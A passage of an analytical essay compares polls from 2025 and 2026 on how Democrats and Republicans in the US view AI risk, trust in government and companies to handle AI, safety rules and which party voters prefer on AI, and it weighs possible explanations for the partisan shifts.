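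They also report that party had no significant effect once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. But most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology removes much of what makes the parties different. The finding suggests that party labels add little beyond ideology, but Democrats and Republicans may still hold different views.

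Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) accurately reports a "bipartisan majority" for regulation in the Reuters/Ipsos survey, but Democrats often felt more strongly than Republicans. In the table, "strong" answers are "strongly agree", "strongly oppose" or "very concerned", and each gap shows how many percentage points higher Democrats were.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Gap in strong answers |
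|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for humanity | 49% | 49% | 0 | 1 |
| Government should regulate AI for economic stability | 69% | 62% | 7 | 7 |
| Government should regulate AI for public safety | 78% | 69% | 9 | 9 |
| Concerned about rivals using AI to cause political chaos | 85% | 78% | 7 | 17 |
| Concerned about the electricity AI requires | 69% | 55% | 14 | 15 |
| Opposed to fewer restrictions on AI | 76% | 67% | 9 | 19 |

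The margin of error on these gaps is at most about 4 points, so nearly all of them are real, but they are small by the standards of American politics. In the same survey, 89% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans agreed that climate change was making extreme heatwaves more frequent. The largest gap on AI was in strong opposition to fewer restrictions, which 41% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans expressed. Voters who feel strongly about an issue are more likely to act on it, so the parties could face unequal pressure even though most of their supporters agree.

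Most Republicans disagreed with the administration's general approach of having fewer restrictions. Only 31% supported it and 67% opposed it, although 86% approved of Trump's performance as president. But the question didn't mention Trump, and some Republicans might have answered differently if they had known they were disagreeing with him.

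## 2026: trust in government changes sides while support for rules stays broad

By early 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, the reverse of 2024, when Biden was president. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults with one from 2024. The table shows the shares who had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

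| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 2024 | 54% | 70% | 16 points (Republicans higher) |
| Government | 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points (Democrats higher) |
| Companies | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 1 point (Republicans higher) |
| Companies | 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 points (Democrats higher) |

The partisan gap in trust in government swung by 29 points, well beyond the margin of error of 4 or 5 points for a change measured with samples of this size. Democrats moved 20 points and Republicans moved 9.

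Even with their own party in the White House, 61% of Republicans lacked confidence in the government. A good part of their distrust under Biden was therefore probably distrust of the federal government in general. Republicans had looked much more trusting in Pew's March 2025 survey, but that survey measured trust in "the U.S.", not in its government.

This switch between the parties largely doesn't show in national figures. In an early 2026 poll of registered voters, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a view Fox News describes as largely consistent since 2023. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes Republicans as divided, while Democrats and independents mostly doubt that the government will do so.

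The swing on companies was smaller, at 13 points, but more surprising, because a new president doesn't change who runs them. Company reputations show a similar shift. According to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*, OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris ratings published in May was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. For Anthropic it was only 1 point. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This may have kept Republicans from warming to it as they did to its competitors.

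Age can't explain much of the gap between the parties, though Axios suggests it may also play a part because younger people lean Democratic and worry more about jobs. In the Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages. Generation Z was at most 9 points more likely than any older generation to expect this. If Generation Z's share of Democrats were 10 points higher than its share of Republicans, age would account for less than 1 point of the 8-point gap.

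### Rules for powerful AI

The parties showed no comparable split over rules. In the June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Democrats and Republicans also agreed at similar rates that Congress should address the risk of losing control (87% and 82%) and that the most powerful systems need a guaranteed "off switch" (88% and 83%). AIPI asked people to agree or disagree with each statement and gave no opposing arguments. People tend to agree with statements presented this way, so the small gaps are more informative than the high totals.

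A blunter question drew less support. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late September 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, which it presents as Bryson Gillette's own. Bryson Gillette is the public affairs firm that had run the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll. In the new survey, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. AIPI's statement drew 82% support nationally, perhaps because people who would welcome such systems once they are safe could also agree with it.

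Age divided voters more than party did in the May Fox News poll. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those 65 and over put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The gap between the parties on this question was 6 points, small enough to be chance.

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that most Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, even with their own party in power. Most Democrats and independents agreed, as did 65% of adults overall.

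Safety testing was a partial exception, because the gap depended on how AIPI described it. These results come from the same June poll:

| Policy, as AIPI described it | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by government experts, which the federal government is already arranging with companies | 56% | 65% | 9 points (Republicans higher) |
| A formal review that White House officials are considering | 64% | 66% | 2 points (Republicans higher) |
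| A bill in Congress requiring companies to run safety tests | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Required government review rather than voluntary review | 70% | 62% | 8 points (Democrats higher) |
| A formal review similar to that for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 12 points (Democrats higher) |

The margin of error on each gap is 9 or 10 points, so only the gap in the last row is clearly more than chance. But the gaps in the first and last rows differ by 21 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Republican support changed little, staying between 62% and 72%. Democratic support varied by 20 points and was lowest for testing by the current government. 28% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans opposed such testing.

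Distrust of Trump's government is an obvious explanation for the low Democratic figure. Another is that some Democrats may have opposed the existing arrangement as too weak, since it sounded voluntary.

### Other countries and China

The parties differed more on whether to act with other countries. In Fox's May poll, Democrats were about 20 points more likely than Republicans to favor coordinating AI regulation with other countries, and independents split evenly. AIPI found a much smaller gap in June, when 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported working with other countries on shared safety standards. AIPI compared these standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety and mentioned coordination with allies, while Fox made people choose between coordinating and acting alone. A Republican could support standards shared with allies and still prefer that the US act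 independently in general.

Competition with China makes slowing AI development less attractive, especially to Trump's voters. In a September Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's conclusion that many people, "particularly President Donald Trump's voters", also prioritize keeping the lead.

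A poll in March points the other way. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was riskier, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow a country like China to become the world leader. Limited regulation was chosen as the greater risk by 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats, while nearly a quarter of all voters were unsure. The 6-point gap could be chance, but it doesn't show that Republicans are keener on the AI race.

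In AIPI's June polling, support for national advantage depended on what it was weighed against. 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans put keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage ahead of developers' freedom to innovate. When the choice was instead between safety reviews and helping American companies develop AI quickly, 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans preferred reviews. Many Republicans who care about rivals apparently see security rules as part of competing with them.

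The gap was wider on limits to data centers, the buildings that house AI computers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October, 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported restrictions on building them. Concerns about electricity bills and nearby communities also affect these answers, so the gap is weak evidence of how the parties differ on the dangers of AI itself.

### After Trump's "hoax" remark

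On September 14, 2026, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). The remark fit the "all-gas, no-brakes" approach to AI that Rothschild (2026) attributes to him in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. By early October, Trump had announced that several leading developers would voluntarily follow safety principles, including independent audits. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

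In surveys taken in the weeks after the "hoax" remark, Democrats were much more worried about AI than Republicans. From September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). From September 24 to 28, the AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults from its probability panel, and 76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 64% of all adults said AI was developing too fast, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

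Republicans may have changed their views after September 14, but these polls can't establish that they did, or that the remark caused this 22-point gap. Around the start of June, the gap was only 5 points in YouGov (2026), with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying that AI was advancing too quickly. But YouGov and AP-NORC use different panels and wording, and Fox News had already found early in the year that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast". The gap in YouGov's September poll is also limited evidence, because it concerns the strongest answer and Democrats already gave strong answers more often in 2025.

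There is less reason to suspect a large change in support for rules. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of results, covers a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, immediately after the remark. It found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. The page names no pollster, but AIPI probably ran the survey, since the method note is much like AIPI's, including the weighting for attention checks.

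In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the poll, says a third of Republicans thought the administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. The 19-point gap on regulation is about twice as wide as the gaps in the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos survey. In that survey, 69% of Republicans supported regulation, but the question was about regulation for public safety, which is easier to accept than "stricter" regulation, and the sample was of all adults.

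Two pollsters repeated questions across the period, and their national results barely changed. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reports that 64% of likely voters favored government regulation in September, up from 61% in March. Quinnipiac University found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. These stable totals make a collapse in Republican support unlikely, but they could hide a smaller shift. If Republicans are a third of voters, a 9-point fall among them would lower the total by 3 points, and a similar rise among Democrats would cancel it.

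There is even less evidence about Trump's acceptance of guardrails. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a November survey of registered voters in which 26% approved of his handling of AI. A national approval figure can't show whether Republican support for rules had grown.

### Trust in one's own party, or agreement with its leaders?

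People may simply trust a regulator more when their own party runs it. If so, the party with more confidence in government should switch when the White House changes parties, while worry about AI and support for rules should stay the same. Alternatively, people may be adopting their leaders' views of AI itself. In that case, Republicans should follow Trump toward less worry, more trust in AI companies and less support for rules, and the gaps between the parties on all three should grow.

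The first explanation predicts the reversal in Pew's government question. It explains the results for companies less well, unless people trust companies more when they trust the government that supervises them. Leaders' influence explains those results better, including Anthropic's small gap. It also fits the fall in Republican worry between 2023 and 2025, although that fall may have begun before Trump returned to office.

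But if Republicans were closely following Trump, far fewer of them should favor rules. One reason they haven't followed may be that many don't know where he stands. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's overall performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% were unsure. Asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. Trump's statements, which moved from "hoax" to "guardrails" in under two months, did little to clarify his position. Republican support for rules could still weaken if his opposition became better known.

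Democrats' lack of confidence in government regulation rose by 20 points. A reaction against Trump is a much more plausible explanation than following leaders, because Rothschild describes Democrats as "all over the map" on AI policy, with no unified vision to follow.

AIPI's questions about testing can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict the same result. A Republican may support a White House review because Republicans would run it, or because the White House wants it. AIPI asked everyone the same questions, but telling the explanations apart would take a survey experiment that randomly varied which party's leaders endorsed a rule and, separately, who would enforce it.

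From these results, I think distrust of a government run by the other party played the larger role in changing views on regulation, while leaders may have influenced worry about AI and trust in companies.

### How much AI matters to voters

Few voters treated AI as a leading issue, even when they thought it extremely dangerous. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI.

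Saying they "don't care" is too strong, because a person can worry about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first. If a question allows only two issues, that person can't name AI as a third. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

In August, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults to choose the country's most important problem from a list that didn't include AI. Only 7% chose "other" (8% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans), which suggests that few can have had AI in mind. In AIPI's June poll, 75% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans expected AI to become a more important political issue.

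After the September warnings about AI, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails. This figure doesn't measure how many voters would choose a candidate for that reason.

### Which party voters prefer on AI

Neither party had a consistent advantage. The table combines results from Rothschild, Labow, the Quinnipiac University Poll and a March NBC News poll whose results the blog The Greek Courier (2026) reposted.

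| Poll in 2026 | Democrats better | Republicans better | Chose neither party, or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 56% |

The last column varies so much largely because the polls offered different answer options. NBC and AP-NORC reported large groups who trusted neither party (33% and 39%) or saw them as equal. In Quinnipiac's poll, people had to volunteer that there was no difference, and only 13% did. Polls that push people toward a party can therefore show a lead based on weak or barely formed preferences.

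Party loyalty on AI was also unusually weak. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI, and roughly three in ten trusted neither (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the NBC survey, called the issue "up for grabs".

Siena's 2-point Republican lead and Quinnipiac's 13-point Democratic lead are probably too far apart for chance to explain the difference. With about 1,000 voters in each poll, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points. Timing may have contributed, since Siena released its results the day after Trump's "hoax" remark and must have done most of its interviews before the remark. Rasmussen Reports, which interviewed 1,074 likely voters on September 16, 17 and 20, also found what it called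 a "significant advantage" for Democrats. But AP-NORC found a near tie even later, so any Democratic gain after the remark was either small or limited to people with no firm view of either party.
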